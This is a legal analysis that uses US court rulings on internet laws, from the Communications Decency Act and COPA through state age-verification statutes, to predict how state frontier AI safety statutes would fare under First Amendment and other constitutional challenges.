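# What the Court Record of Internet Regulation Predicts for Frontier AI Statutes

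## Frontier AI statutes and how courts review laws

Three American states have passed laws that put safety duties on the companies building the most powerful AI models. Judges in the United States may refuse to enforce a law that conflicts with the Constitution, but AI cases are too few and too recent to show whether these laws will stay in force. The best available evidence of how judges will treat them is the record of internet cases, which goes back three decades. Since 1996 Congress and the states have passed laws on indecent material, age checks, social media, deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings of real people) and corporate disclosure. Companies and civil liberties groups challenged many of them, mostly under the First Amendment, which bars government from abridging the freedom of speech. Courts blocked a good number and upheld others. This evidence is imperfect because most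 of the internet laws concerned what people may post or see, whereas a good part of the AI laws concerns how a company runs its laboratory.

In this report, a frontier AI statute is a law that places safety, reporting or audit duties on developers of the most computationally intensive AI models. California has SB 53, New York the RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) says all three rest on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, finds much the same duties in each law. A developer must write and publish a safety framework that sets out which severe harms it looks for and how it would prevent them, with sensitive passages removed if necessary. It must assess its models' risks, act to reduce them, and guard the models'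 weights (the numbers that determine their output) against theft. It must also tell the state about serious incidents. California and Illinois protect whistleblowers as well. Only Illinois requires an outside audit, while California and New York require a developer to disclose whether it used one.

### The course of a lawsuit

Federal courts hear only live disputes, so a challenger must first show standing, meaning a present or imminent injury that the law causes and a court order would cure. Under the rule the Supreme Court applied in *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus* (2014), a company may sue before it breaks the law or is fined if it intends to do something the law arguably forbids and faces a credible threat of enforcement. The defendant is normally the official who would enforce the law, because the Constitution shields the states themselves from most suits in federal court. In *X.AI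 LLC v. Ellison*, a 2026 case over Minnesota's ban on AI "nudification" tools, the defendant is therefore the state's attorney general, Keith Ellison. The plaintiff, xAI, is Elon Musk's AI company, which makes the Grok chatbot.

Standing is usually easy to establish for a company that a law plainly covers. But Minnesota moved to dismiss xAI's suit partly for lack of standing, according to AI Challenge Watch's case page for *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. xAI maintains that its image tool already has strong protections against making the images the law targets, and a state can argue that a law doesn't harm a company that already does what it requires. Frontier developers that voluntarily publish safety frameworks would face the same argument. They would have a decent answer, because being required to publish what the state prescribes is different from choosing to publish.

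A developer could challenge a frontier statute, as could a trade association on its members' behalf. NetChoice, whose members include Google and Meta, brought many of the internet cases. But CSIS found that the frontier bills that became law were the modest ones, close to existing industry practice, so large developers may see little to gain from suing. xAI has been more willing to sue than most, challenging AI laws in California, Colorado and Minnesota between December 2025 and July 2026, though none was a frontier statute. The federal government could also sue. Following a December 2025 executive order, the Attorney General set up an AI Litigation Task Force at the Department of Justice, whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws at odds with the administration's policy of minimal regulation. The memo creating the task force lists grounds other than speech, the first being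 that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce.

A final ruling can take years, so challengers usually start by asking for a preliminary injunction, an order that stops enforcement while the case goes on. Under *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), a challenger must show that it is likely to win the case, that it is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order, that the balance of hardships favors it, and that the order would serve the public interest. Harm is irreparable if money paid later cannot make up for it. In a speech case, a challenger that shows it is likely to win tends to meet the other requirements too, because courts since *Elrod v. Burns* (1976) have treated even a brief loss of free speech as irreparable. A preliminary ruling on an internet law is therefore usually a judge's prediction of who will win on the constitutional question.

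The Minnesota case went differently. The law took effect on August 1, 2026, with penalties of up to $500,000. xAI sued on July 27 and two days later asked for a preliminary injunction or, failing that, a temporary restraining order, a short emergency order that a judge can issue before a full hearing. Judge Donovan Frank refused the restraining order on July 31, writing that a delay of nearly three months after the governor signed the law "suggests that harm is not immediate." On September 4 he refused the injunction too, citing the same lack of diligence, no irreparable harm, and a balance of interests that tipped "steeply" toward the state. He did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win, so the ruling does not indicate whether the law is constitutional.

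Either side can appeal a preliminary ruling without waiting for the case to end. Appeals over the three frontier statutes would go to different regional federal appeals courts, the Ninth Circuit for California, the Second for New York and the Seventh for Illinois. A decision in one circuit does not bind judges in another, so courts could uphold a duty in New York and block an identical one in California until the Supreme Court settled the question.

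Appeals are also slow. The closest existing case to a suit against a frontier statute is xAI's challenge to California's AB 2013, which makes developers publish summaries of their training data. According to CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, a guide by an advocacy group that supports the law, xAI sued on December 29, 2025, and the trial court denied a preliminary injunction in March 2026, finding that the company had standing but had not shown that it was likely to succeed. Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026) reported that the Ninth Circuit heard argument on November 18, 2026, and had published no decision ten days later. The trial judge has paused his proceedings in the meantime. Eleven months after xAI sued, developers must still publish the summaries, and the constitutional claims are unresolved.

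A party that cannot wait that long may ask the appeals court, and then the Supreme Court, for an emergency order. If the trial judge refused to block the law, the challenger asks for an injunction pending appeal. If the judge blocked it, the state asks for a stay, which suspends the injunction. xAI sought an injunction pending appeal in Minnesota and won. On October 2, four weeks after Frank's ruling, the Eighth Circuit halted the ban, according to the Reuters story in MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). The order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026), which cites local coverage. The judges presumably thought xAI had a respectable case. But the order is weak evidence of how judges regard such laws, because it came before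 any court had written about the First Amendment question.

If the case goes to final judgment, the trial court takes evidence before ruling, and a challenger who wins gets a permanent injunction. The loser can appeal and then ask the Supreme Court to hear the case, though the Court usually declines. Since *Trump v. CASA* (2025), federal judges may generally protect only the parties before them, so if one developer wins an injunction, the law still applies to its competitors. That limit would matter less for a frontier statute than for most laws, because the statutes cover a handful of companies and a single suit by a trade association could cover nearly all of them.

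Severability allows a court to strike an invalid provision of a law and leave the rest in force. For a state law, courts apply that state's own severability rules, and they generally ask whether the remainder can work alone and whether the legislature would have wanted it alone. If a statute required a developer to publish a safety plan, secure its model weights, and publicly explain any departure from the plan, a court could strike the duty to publish the plan and keep the security duty. The duty to explain departures would probably be struck too, because it would have no plan to refer to.

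### Facial and as-applied challenges

A challenger must also decide how much of the law to attack. In an as-applied challenge, a company argues that the state may not enforce the law against it in its particular circumstances. In a facial challenge, it argues that the law is invalid in all or a large share of its applications. Outside speech cases, a facial challenger must show that no set of circumstances exists in which the law would be valid, a standard from *United States v. Salerno* (1987) that few can meet. In First Amendment cases, the challenger only has to show that a substantial share of the law's applications would be unconstitutional, weighed against those within what the Supreme Court calls its "plainly legitimate sweep."

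For years many litigants and judges took that as permission to argue only about a law's main targets. The Supreme Court rejected this approach in 2024 in *Moody v. NetChoice*, which concerned NetChoice's challenges to Florida and Texas laws on large internet platforms. The justices threw out both appeals courts' judgments and sent the cases back because neither court had properly analyzed the facial challenge. They noted that the Court "has made facial challenges hard to win." The Congressional Research Service's *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024) summarizes the holding as requiring judges to consider the full scope of a law's applications before finding it unconstitutional on its face.

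A facial challenge requires three steps, which EPIC's *Far from a Punt* describes as a heavier burden of evidence. The challenger has to set out everything the law applies to. The court then has to decide which of those applications are constitutional, and weigh the unconstitutional ones against the rest. Lyons (2024), in *NetChoice and the Art of the Facial Challenge*, found it odd that a majority of the justices endorsed the platforms' view of their own editorial rights, yet the platforms failed to win the case because they had brought a facial challenge.

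*Moody* soon affected lower-court rulings. Shortly before the decision, a Mississippi trial judge had blocked the state's law on minors' use of internet platforms. In April 2025 the Fifth Circuit (2025) threw out the injunction because the judge should have analyzed the facts in more detail before finding that NetChoice was likely to succeed.

It is less clear how much *Moody* would protect a frontier statute. A social media law may reach thousands of services that work in different ways, so examining all of its applications is laborious. A frontier statute reaches a few developers who must all produce the same kind of document, so its applications are few and similar. The Ninth Circuit reasoned along these lines in *NetChoice v. Bonta* and *X Corp. v. Bonta*, both decided within about ten weeks of *Moody*. It allowed facial challenges to two California reporting duties because each duty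 raised the same First Amendment problem for every company it covered. *Moody* therefore protects a law with varied applications much better than it protects a uniform duty to write a report.

### Four tests and one invented rule

How closely a judge examines a law depends on the kind of speech involved and what the law does to it, as the Congressional Research Service's *First Amendment Challenges to Regulation of Social Media* explains. Judges use four main tests, three of which apply to speech. The wording of those three below draws on *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026), a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI.

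| Test | When courts use it | What it takes for the law to stand |
|---|---|---|
| Rational-basis review | Economic and safety rules that burden neither speech nor another fundamental right | A rational connection to some legitimate aim; the challenger must rule out every conceivable one |
| *Zauderer* review | Rules that make businesses disclose information about what they sell | Information that is "purely factual and uncontroversial," a reasonable relation to a substantial interest, and no undue burden |
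| Intermediate scrutiny | Rules that burden speech regardless of its content; in the *Central Hudson* version, rules on commercial speech such as advertising | An important interest, and not much more burden on speech than it needs; under *Central Hudson*, the rule must also advance the interest directly |
| Strict scrutiny | Content-based laws, which apply to speech because of its subject or message | A compelling interest and narrow tailoring to it |

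Suppose a rule requires developers to post the results of the safety tests they ran on a frontier model on their websites before releasing it, and a developer sues.

Under rational-basis review, the state's lawyer only has to suggest that customers might avoid a model that did badly. The lawyer needs no evidence that any customer would, and the state wins almost automatically.

A test score, such as the share of questions on handling pathogens that a model answered correctly, is a fact about a product. Under *Zauderer*, the developer would still argue that experts disagree over whether such scores measure danger, and that posting them as "safety" results takes a side in a scientific dispute. It would also argue that the results could show rivals and attackers where the model is weak, though the state could weaken this objection by allowing redactions. The state would probably win, because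 most disclosure laws survive once a court decides that *Zauderer* applies.

*Central Hudson* moves the burden onto the state, which would have to show that publication directly advances public safety and that the rule is no more extensive than necessary. The developer's best argument is that the state could instead require a confidential report to a state agency. The state's best answer is that outside researchers cannot check a report they never see. Either side could win, and the outcome would depend largely on the evidence and on whether the legislature had asked for raw results or a summary.

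The rule would probably fail strict scrutiny. Preventing mass death is a compelling interest, but the state would have trouble showing that the rule is narrowly tailored to it. A confidential report would achieve much of the same purpose without forcing anyone to speak in public, which is a good argument against the rule under *Central Hudson* and a nearly decisive one under strict scrutiny. The developer would also object that the rule exempts smaller companies whose models may be just as capable.

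Depending on which test the court applies to the same provision, the state may be nearly certain to win, likely to win, as likely to win as to lose, or likely to lose, so lawyers fight hardest over the choice of test. In its ongoing California case, xAI wants strict scrutiny, and the state wants a lenient standard for factual product disclosures. Judge Jesus Bernal chose *Central Hudson*. He thought the training-data summaries were probably commercial speech because they help people compare models, but he found the case too different from the misleading advertising at issue in *Zauderer*. Courts disagree about how far *Zauderer* reaches.

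Small changes in a rule's wording can change which test a court applies. If the invented rule required developers only to run the tests and not to publish anything, it would regulate conduct, and courts would probably apply rational-basis review. If it required them to post their opinion on whether the model is safe for children, strict scrutiny would become more likely. The Ninth Circuit applied that standard in 2024 to a California law that required online businesses to report on the risk of exposing children to harmful content, partly because the law made them "opine." Sokhansanj and Arnold therefore advise legislators to ask for facts rather than judgments.

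Some constitutional claims don't depend on these levels of review, so a duty that easily passes rational-basis review can still fail on other grounds. xAI also argues that AB 2013 is too vague for a company to know what it must publish, and that forcing companies to disclose trade secrets amounts to taking property without payment. A court can also strike down a state law under the dormant Commerce Clause, the constitutional limit on state laws that discriminate against or unduly burden interstate trade, or because federal law preempts (displaces) it.

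### What counts as surviving

A court may block all of a law, block only some of its provisions, or leave it in force but interpret it narrowly to avoid a constitutional problem. For instance, a judge might read "safety tests" in the invented rule to mean only tests for mass-casualty risks. State courts have fairly broad freedom to narrow their own states' statutes this way, but federal courts may narrow a state law only where its text readily allows it.

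Legislators can also retreat before any judge rules, as happened in Colorado. The Colorado AI Act, which is not a frontier statute, regulated "high-risk" AI systems. xAI sued in April 2026, and the Justice Department filed its own complaint on April 24, alleging among other things that the act compelled speech. According to McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor's enforcement blocked*, a magistrate judge approved an order on April 27 that xAI and the state had jointly requested. xAI would delay its full motion for a preliminary injunction until Colorado finished writing the act's regulations or replaced the act. On May 14 Governor Jared Polis signed a narrower replacement focused on transparency and consumer rights. It is due to take effect on January 1, 2027, unless xAI's pending challenge delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced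 by Narrower Statute* (2026).

EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* says the new text drops many of the provisions that xAI had attacked, which could leave some or all of xAI's claims moot, meaning there would be no live dispute to decide. No judge ruled on the original act. The lawsuit was surely part of the pressure to amend it, but how large a part is hard to tell because Polis had already backed a proposed ten-year federal moratorium on state AI regulation.

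Congress can also displace state laws by passing its own. A bipartisan House draft of June 2026 would preempt state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A Senate draft would also override state AI laws and would give the federal government power over unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (September 2026).

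Because the question is what courts will do, a law fails here only if a court order currently stops the government from enforcing it, whatever the legal ground and however early the stage of the case. If the order blocks only some duties, only those duties have failed. An order that protects only the companies that sued also counts, because a frontier statute covers so few developers. A law that a court has narrowed survives in its narrower form. If a higher court lifts an injunction, the law counts as surviving again. Repeal, postponement and displacement by a new act of Congress are separate outcomes because legislators choose them, even when a lawsuit has pushed them to it. An injunction based on a ruling that existing federal law preempts a state statute counts as a failure, because a judge made that decision.

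By this measure, AB 2013 currently survives and Minnesota's nudification ban does not. Neither label should carry much weight on its own, because the Eighth Circuit gave no reasons for halting the Minnesota ban, and Judge Bernal, while leaving AB 2013 in force, wrote that xAI might still have "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits."

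## Criminal bans on indecent material: the Communications Decency Act and COPA

Congress first tried to regulate what people say on the internet in February 1996, when about 40 million people used it. The Communications Decency Act (CDA) made it a crime to expose minors to "indecent" material online, and the Supreme Court struck down its main provisions sixteen months later. In 1998 Congress passed a narrower law, the Child Online Protection Act (COPA), to fix the defects the Court had found in the CDA, but federal courts kept it from ever taking effect. Comparing the two laws shows unusually clearly which changes help a speech law in court.

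### What the 1996 law banned

The CDA was one part of the Telecommunications Act of 1996, a 103-page law mostly about competition among telephone and television companies. Committees held extensive hearings on the other parts, but none had examined the indecency provisions, which came from an amendment that Senator James Exon offered on the Senate floor. A Senate committee held a one-day hearing on them only after the vote, and Senator Patrick Leahy complained there that the Senate had gone in "willy-nilly."

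One provision made it a crime to knowingly send an "obscene or indecent" message to someone the sender knew was under 18. The other made it a crime to send a particular minor, or display online "in a manner available to" minors, anything that depicted or described "sexual or excretory activities or organs" in terms "patently offensive as measured by contemporary community standards." Because almost any public web page was available to minors, the display ban applied to nearly everyone who published such material on the web. Each crime carried up to two years in prison, a fine, or both.

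The law offered two affirmative defenses, which a defendant had to raise and prove after being charged. A speaker could show that he had in good faith taken reasonable, effective and appropriate steps to keep minors out, or that he had required a verified credit card, debit account, adult access code or adult identification number.

### *Reno v. ACLU*

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and 19 other plaintiffs sued as soon as President Clinton signed the law. Another 27, including Apple, Microsoft and the American Library Association, filed a second suit. A week after the signing, a judge temporarily blocked the ban on indecent messages, and a three-judge court later issued a preliminary injunction against both provisions. The government appealed directly to the U.S. Supreme Court, which upheld the injunction in *Reno v. American Civil Liberties Union* (1997). Justice John Paul Stevens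 wrote for seven justices. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor and Chief Justice William Rehnquist agreed with most of the result, but would have kept the ban for messages that an adult sends knowing that every recipient is a minor.

The justices had to decide how strictly to review the law. The government relied on three cases in which the Court had upheld limits on sexual or indecent material: a ban on selling it to minors, an agency's warning to a radio station over a profane afternoon broadcast, and a zoning rule for adult cinemas. Stevens thought all three differed from the CDA. The sales ban let parents buy the material for their children. The radio warning punished nobody and came from an agency that knew the medium. The zoning case could not justify the CDA, which was a criminal ban on speech because of its content. The internet also lacked the features that had led the Court to tolerate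 closer regulation of broadcasting, such as a shortage of frequencies, and the trial court had found that users seldom came upon explicit material by accident. The Court therefore gave speech on the internet full First Amendment protection and applied the strictest review to the CDA.

The law's undefined terms were a serious weakness. Congress did not define "indecent" or "patently offensive," or explain how the two standards related. The government answered that "patently offensive" came from the *Miller* test for obscenity, the category of sexual material that the First Amendment does not protect. But *Miller* has three parts. The material must appeal to a "prurient" (sexual) interest, it must show, in a patently offensive way, sexual conduct that the law specifically defines, and it must lack serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. Congress used only some of the second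 part and left out the requirement of a specific definition. One part of a three-part test can be vague on its own even if the whole test is clear enough. Under the law, a speaker could not be sure that a serious discussion of birth control or prison rape was legal.

Vagueness is usually a due process claim, based on the right to fair notice of what the law forbids. One of the three trial judges would have struck the CDA down partly on that ground. The Supreme Court did not decide the due process claim, but it treated vagueness as part of the free speech problem. People who face prison and can't tell what is banned will avoid more lawful speech than they would under a clear ban.

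The justices gave even more weight to the burden on adults. The trial court had found no effective way to determine the age of people in chat rooms, newsgroups or mailing lists, so an adult who posted to a large group had to assume that it included minors. An opponent of the discussion could also shut it down by announcing that a minor was present, since everyone would then count as knowing it. Stevens pointed out that a parent could go to prison for e-mailing birth control information to a 17-year-old at college if the college town found it offensive.

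Adults have a right to send and receive indecent speech that is not obscene. The government could limit that speech to protect children only if it proved that no less restrictive measure would work as well. Alternatives suggested during the case included requiring labels that parental software could read, exempting material with artistic or educational value, and treating parts of the internet differently. The trial court had also found that reasonably effective parental software would soon be widely available. The government had not shown that these measures would be less effective, and Congress had made no detailed findings.

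The law's defenses did not save it either. The government proposed that speakers could label, or "tag," their indecent messages, but the defense required "effective" steps, and the software to read the tags did not exist. Checking credit cards or passwords was possible for sites that already charged for pornography, but too expensive for most noncommercial sites. The defenses therefore protected commercial pornographers better than groups that posted safer-sex advice for teenagers.

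The Court applied the CDA's severability clause once, deleting the words "or indecent" from the message provision and leaving a ban on sending obscene messages to minors. The display provision did not mention obscenity separately, so the Court could not keep part of it in the same way, and the justices would not rewrite it. The rest of the Telecommunications Act stayed in force, including Section 230, which nobody had challenged and which shields online services from liability for material supplied by others. Members of the House had offered Section 230 as a substitute for Exon's amendment because they thought parents could protect children with software, but Congress enacted both.

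### The second attempt

President Clinton signed COPA on October 21, 1998. Congress answered *Reno* almost point by point.

| | CDA (1996) | COPA (1998) |
|---|---|---|
| Where it applied | E-mail, newsgroups, chat rooms and the web | The web only |
| Who could break it | Anyone | Anyone publishing "for commercial purposes" |
| Material covered | "Indecent" or "patently offensive," with no definition | "Harmful to minors," with a three-part definition |
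| Age of a minor | Under 18 | Under 17 |
| Maximum criminal penalty | Two years in prison and a fine | Six months in prison and a $50,000 fine, plus up to $50,000 a day for intentional violations |
| Defense | Effective good-faith steps, or a card or adult code | A card, an adult code, a digital age certificate or any other reasonable and feasible measure |

The new definition adapted all three parts of *Miller* to children. Material judged "as a whole" was harmful to minors only if an average person applying community standards would find it designed to appeal to minors' sexual interest, it showed sexual acts or nudity in a way patently offensive for minors, and it lacked serious value for minors.

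In a letter of October 5, 1998, the Justice Department warned Congress that enforcing COPA could draw prosecutors away from child pornography cases, that children could still reach foreign sites, and that the text contained "troubling ambiguities."

### Ten years of injunctions

The ACLU and other plaintiffs sued the day after COPA's signing. On February 1, 1999, a federal trial judge in Philadelphia issued a preliminary injunction. The ACLU's *Rejecting Cyber-Censorship, Court Defends Online "Marketplace of Ideas"* reported that his 49-page opinion listed 68 findings of fact, and that he treated the burden on speech, not the burden on the plaintiffs' profits, as the relevant one.

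In 2000 the Third Circuit, the appeals court that covers Pennsylvania, upheld the injunction for a different reason. It reasoned that web publishers can't keep a page out of a particular town, so the phrase "community standards" might force all of them to obey the most puritanical community in the country. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling by eight votes to one on May 13, 2002. It held only that the phrase did not by itself make the law invalid, and it sent the case back with the injunction still in place. The Third Circuit upheld the injunction again in March 2003, on broader grounds.

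On June 29, 2004, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 5–4 in *Ashcroft v. American Civil Liberties Union* that COPA was probably unconstitutional and sent the case to trial. The majority gave practical reasons for keeping the law blocked in the meantime. Publishers could use the age-check defense only after being prosecuted, so many would censor themselves instead. The evidence was also out of date, since the trial judge had made his findings in February 1999 and the number of internet host computers had grown from 36.7 million in 1998 to 233.1 million in 2004.

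The trial ran from October 23 to November 20, 2006. In *American Civil Liberties Union v. Gonzales* (2007), the same judge, Lowell Reed, struck the law down on March 22 and issued a permanent injunction. The Third Circuit upheld his ruling in July 2008, and on January 21, 2009, the Supreme Court declined to hear the government's appeal. By then injunctions had blocked the law for almost ten years, and the government never prosecuted anyone under COPA. A law blocked by a preliminary injunction can go unenforced for that long, and the factual record in a case about AI models would go out of date faster than one about web pages.

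### Filters against age checks

COPA restricted speech because of its content, so strict scrutiny applied. Much of that test concerned whether a less restrictive measure would protect children at least as well. The challengers proposed filtering software, which parents install to block explicit pages on a child's computer. At trial, the government would have to prove that filters were less effective than COPA, so the challengers were "likely to win" at the preliminary stage unless the government could already show this.

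Justice Anthony Kennedy's majority opinion reasoned that filters were less restrictive than COPA because they limit only what reaches one computer, adults can switch them off, and they carry no criminal penalties. The opinion added that filters might also protect children better. One witness had estimated that 40 percent of the harmful material came from abroad, where COPA would have no effect. A commission that Congress had created in COPA had scored the options for effectiveness, giving 7.4 to filters run on an internet provider's servers, 6.5 to filters on home computers, 5.9 to adult identification checks and 5.5 to credit card checks.

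Justice Stephen Breyer argued in dissent that the Court had made the wrong comparison. Filters already existed when Congress passed COPA, and children were still seeing pornography, so he thought the Court should have compared filters alone with filters plus age checks. By that measure, he argued, COPA would clearly have added protection, because filters missed some pornography, blocked innocent pages, cost about $40, and depended on parents who might be at work. Kennedy answered that a government could justify almost any restriction if it only had to show some additional benefit, and that Congress could do much more to promote filters than it had done.

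A policy analyst would probably make Breyer's comparison, because a new law normally adds to the measures people already take. But the Court adopted Kennedy's, which is much harder for governments to satisfy. Kennedy's comparison would matter in a case about a frontier AI statute only if a court applied strict scrutiny. The state would then need evidence that confidential reports did less for safety than published ones.

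At trial, Reed had much better evidence than the justices had seen. He found that filters generally blocked about 95 percent of sexually explicit material. In tests by the government's own experts, AOL's filter blocked 98.7 percent of the explicit pages that came up in the most popular searches, and the others blocked between 87.4 and 98.6 percent. Among explicit pages drawn at random from search engine indexes, AOL's filter blocked about 91 percent and the weakest filter only 39.8 percent. According to the government's expert, AOL's filter also blocked about a fifth of the harmless pages in the popular searches. Reed thought the figures for harmless pages were unreliable because some filters had also been set to block other material, such as violence, and he noted that parents could unblock a page.

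Both sides agreed that much pornography came from abroad. The challengers' expert found that 32 percent of adult membership sites and 58 percent of free ones were foreign. The government's expert found that foreign computers hosted 44 percent of the explicit pages in a sample from MSN's index and 56 percent in a sample from Google's. The judge found that about half of the material was foreign. Even if every American site had obeyed COPA, that half would have remained beyond the law's reach, whereas a filter would have missed about one page in twenty.

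The government's better evidence was that only about 12 percent of the explicit pages returned by searches were foreign. The judge set this figure aside because it measured how often searches returned foreign ones, rather than how much of the web they made up. That reason is questionable, since children presumably find pages by searching. But the figure wouldn't have won the case, because the government needed to show that filters did worse than COPA. If every site it covered had complied, COPA would have put about 88 percent of those pages behind age checks, which is roughly the share the weakest filter blocked on popular searches.

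The age checks would not have worked perfectly either. Card companies forbade websites to treat a payment card as proof of age and would not process a transaction for zero dollars, so free sites could not use cards to check age. The government's expert conceded that cards could not verify age, because minors had them. He estimated that about 22 percent of 12- to 17-year-olds had access to cards, while the challengers estimated that about half of all minors did. Other companies charged between 37 and 97 cents to check a name and address against public records, but they could not tell whether a child had typed in a parent's details. Urban Dictionary, a free online slang dictionary and one of the plaintiffs, had about 40 million visitors in the first ten months of 2006. Checking them all would have cost it between $14.8 million and $38.8 million.

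The challengers' evidence had a weakness too, because a filter protects only children whose parents use one. If half of all families had installed filters that blocked 95 percent of explicit pages, children as a group would have been shielded from less than half of those pages. By the judge's own estimate of how many sites were foreign, COPA would have shielded them from at least as much if every site it covered had obeyed it. The judge answered that the government could subsidize filters, train parents, or require internet providers to supply filters. He didn't have to find that these measures would succeed, because the government carried the burden of proof. The government had also undermined its case by rarely enforcing existing obscenity laws. Between 2000 and 2005, it started fewer than 20 obscenity prosecutions that did not also involve child pornography or similar crimes against minors.

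### Why the repairs failed

COPA's restriction to commercial publishers narrowed the law very little. A publisher was covered if it regularly posted harmful material with the aim of earning a profit, even if it never made one or the material was only a small part of its business. This included free sites supported by advertising. The plaintiffs included Salon, an online news magazine, and Condomania, a condom seller that also published safer-sex advice. The government argued that Congress had meant to cover only commercial pornographers, but the text contained no such limit, and Judge Reed refused to add one.

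The government also argued that a law about commercial publishers regulated commercial speech and should therefore face the more lenient *Central Hudson* test. The judge called this "utterly meritless," since on that theory newspapers that sell advertising would lose most of their protection. Commercial speech is speech that proposes a sale or relates only to the speaker's economic interests, so a legislature can't get the lenient test just by limiting a law to businesses. This matters for frontier statutes because every developer they cover is a business.

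COPA's longer definition of harmful material created new uncertainties. It defined a "minor" as anyone under 17, so publishers could not tell whether to judge material by its effect on a sixteen-year-old or a three-year-old. This hardly matters in a shop, where a clerk can see roughly how old a customer is, but on the web it might decide whether a novel was legal. It was also unclear whether material "as a whole" meant an image, a page or an entire site with its links. The law punished "knowing" and "intentional" violations differently without defining either word. In 2007 the trial judge held that COPA was unconstitutionally vague as well as too restrictive, though the Supreme Court had not relied on vagueness in its 2004 decision.

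Congress limited COPA to the web to address the complaint that the CDA was too broad, but this left out e-mail, chat and file sharing, all of which filters could cover. Reed called this an "interesting conundrum." A broader law would probably restrict too much speech, while a narrower one would protect fewer children and so compare badly with filters. He did not hold the limit against the government, because Congress may tackle a problem in stages, but he did count the gap in coverage of foreign sites against the law.

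In COPA, Congress changed who was covered, what was covered and how severe the punishment was, but the law still held publishers liable for what children might see and required adults to identify themselves to read lawful speech. Many adults would refuse, particularly on sites about sexual health. An alternative that imposed neither burden was available, so a better definition could reduce the harm to speech but not remove the main objection. COPA might fare better today, because in 2025 the Supreme Court adopted a more lenient test for age checks on pornography sites. Several states had also copied the federal bans, and judges struck down some of those copies, partly for burdening interstate commerce.

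### A condition on library money

A third law, the Children's Internet Protection Act of 2000, survived. It required public libraries that wanted federal money for internet access to install filters against obscene images and child pornography, and, for minors, images harmful to them. Librarians could switch the filters off for adults doing lawful research. A three-judge court struck down the library provisions in May 2002, but the Supreme Court reversed that ruling on June 23, 2003, by six votes to three.

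In *United States v. American Library Assn., Inc.* (2003), Chief Justice William Rehnquist wrote for four of the six justices in the majority. He reasoned that libraries had always chosen what to stock and had mostly left pornography out, so filtering was much like declining to buy a book. He also reasoned that Congress could require its money to be used for the purpose it intended, and that a library that disliked the condition could refuse the money. Justices Kennedy and Breyer agreed with the outcome on narrower grounds. Both stressed that an adult could ask a librarian to turn the filter off, and Kennedy left room for an as-applied challenge if a library could not do so promptly.

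The law differed from the CDA and COPA in almost every respect that had troubled the Court. It carried no prison terms, placed no duty on publishers, and left people free to read what they liked at home. It also helped to defeat COPA. In 2004 the majority cited the library case to show that Congress could promote filters, which answered the objection that filtering was a private choice outside the government's control. Breyer quoted Stevens's dissent in the library case, which had described "fundamental defects" in filters, but Stevens had by then joined the majority that preferred filters to COPA. Stevens's votes were consistent, because a poor tool can still be better than a criminal ban, but they show how much a court's decision on a law depends on the alternative it considers.

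This gives limited support to state AI laws, because California, New York and Illinois impose duties on developers directly, not as a condition of payment. It would be more useful to a government that wrote safety duties into its contracts or grants.

### Which features did the damage

The threat of prison made every other defect in the two laws worse. A publisher unsure what "indecent" meant, or whether a jury would accept its age checks, had much more reason to stay silent when facing prison than when facing a modest fine. But criminal penalties alone did not defeat either law. The ban on obscene messages survived *Reno*, though it was in the same subsection as the ban on indecent ones and carried the same two-year sentence.

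Undefined terms caused similar problems, and COPA shows that adding a definition is not always enough. In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Supreme Court said that it tolerates more vagueness in business regulation and in laws with civil penalties, and less in laws that threaten free speech. A developer would therefore have a harder time challenging a duty to secure model weights as too vague than challenging a duty to publish on the same ground.

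The burden on adults was probably the most damaging feature, since both laws had it and COPA lost mainly because filters avoided that burden. Two cases can't settle this, because both laws combined all of these features. A frontier statute places no comparable burden on readers. It affects the speech of the developer, which must publish something it might have kept private.

The lack of evidence is the flaw a legislature can most easily avoid. Congress passed the CDA's bans without a hearing. It did make findings for COPA, including that a ban with age-check defenses was the most effective approach available, but it had not tested whether that approach worked better than filters. The commission it created to compare the options reported in October 2000, two years after COPA became law, and ranked filters first.

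## Age-verification and parental-consent laws

Under COPA, an age check was only a defense to a criminal charge. States have since passed laws that require age checks and punish violations with fines instead of prison. Laws on pornography sites bar minors, while most laws on social media and app stores allow them with a parent's consent. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld Texas's pornography law. By late 2026 appeals courts had also let several states enforce social media laws, although minors have a right to see most of what people post there.

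### How the laws work

The laws differ in who must act, what proof they accept and how much a violation costs.

| Law | Who must act | What it requires | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas H.B. 1181 (2023) | Commercial websites where more than a third of the material is sexual and harmful to minors | Check that visitors are at least 18, through a digital or government ID or records such as mortgage or employment data | $10,000 a day, plus $250,000 if a minor gets in |
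| Ohio's parental-notification law (2023) | Social networks that target children under 16 or can expect them to visit | Get a parent's verifiable consent before a child opens an account, and tell the parent what moderation features exist | $1,000 a day at first, rising to $10,000 a day after 90 days |
| Mississippi H.B. 1126 (2024) | Online services where users can socialize | Make "commercially reasonable" efforts to verify age, and get a parent's consent for users under 18 | $10,000 per violation |
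| Texas App Store Accountability Act (2025) | App stores | Verify users' ages, and get a parent's consent before a minor downloads an app or buys something inside one | $10,000 per violation |

The fines under Ohio's law are small for the companies they target. A site that ignored the law for a year would owe at most about $2.96 million, plus the state's legal costs, on the scale described in the appeals court ruling, *NetChoice, LLC v. Yost* (Clay, Batchelder and Ritz, 2026). A study that Ohio put in evidence estimated that six large platforms together earned nearly $11 billion from advertising to American minors in 2022.

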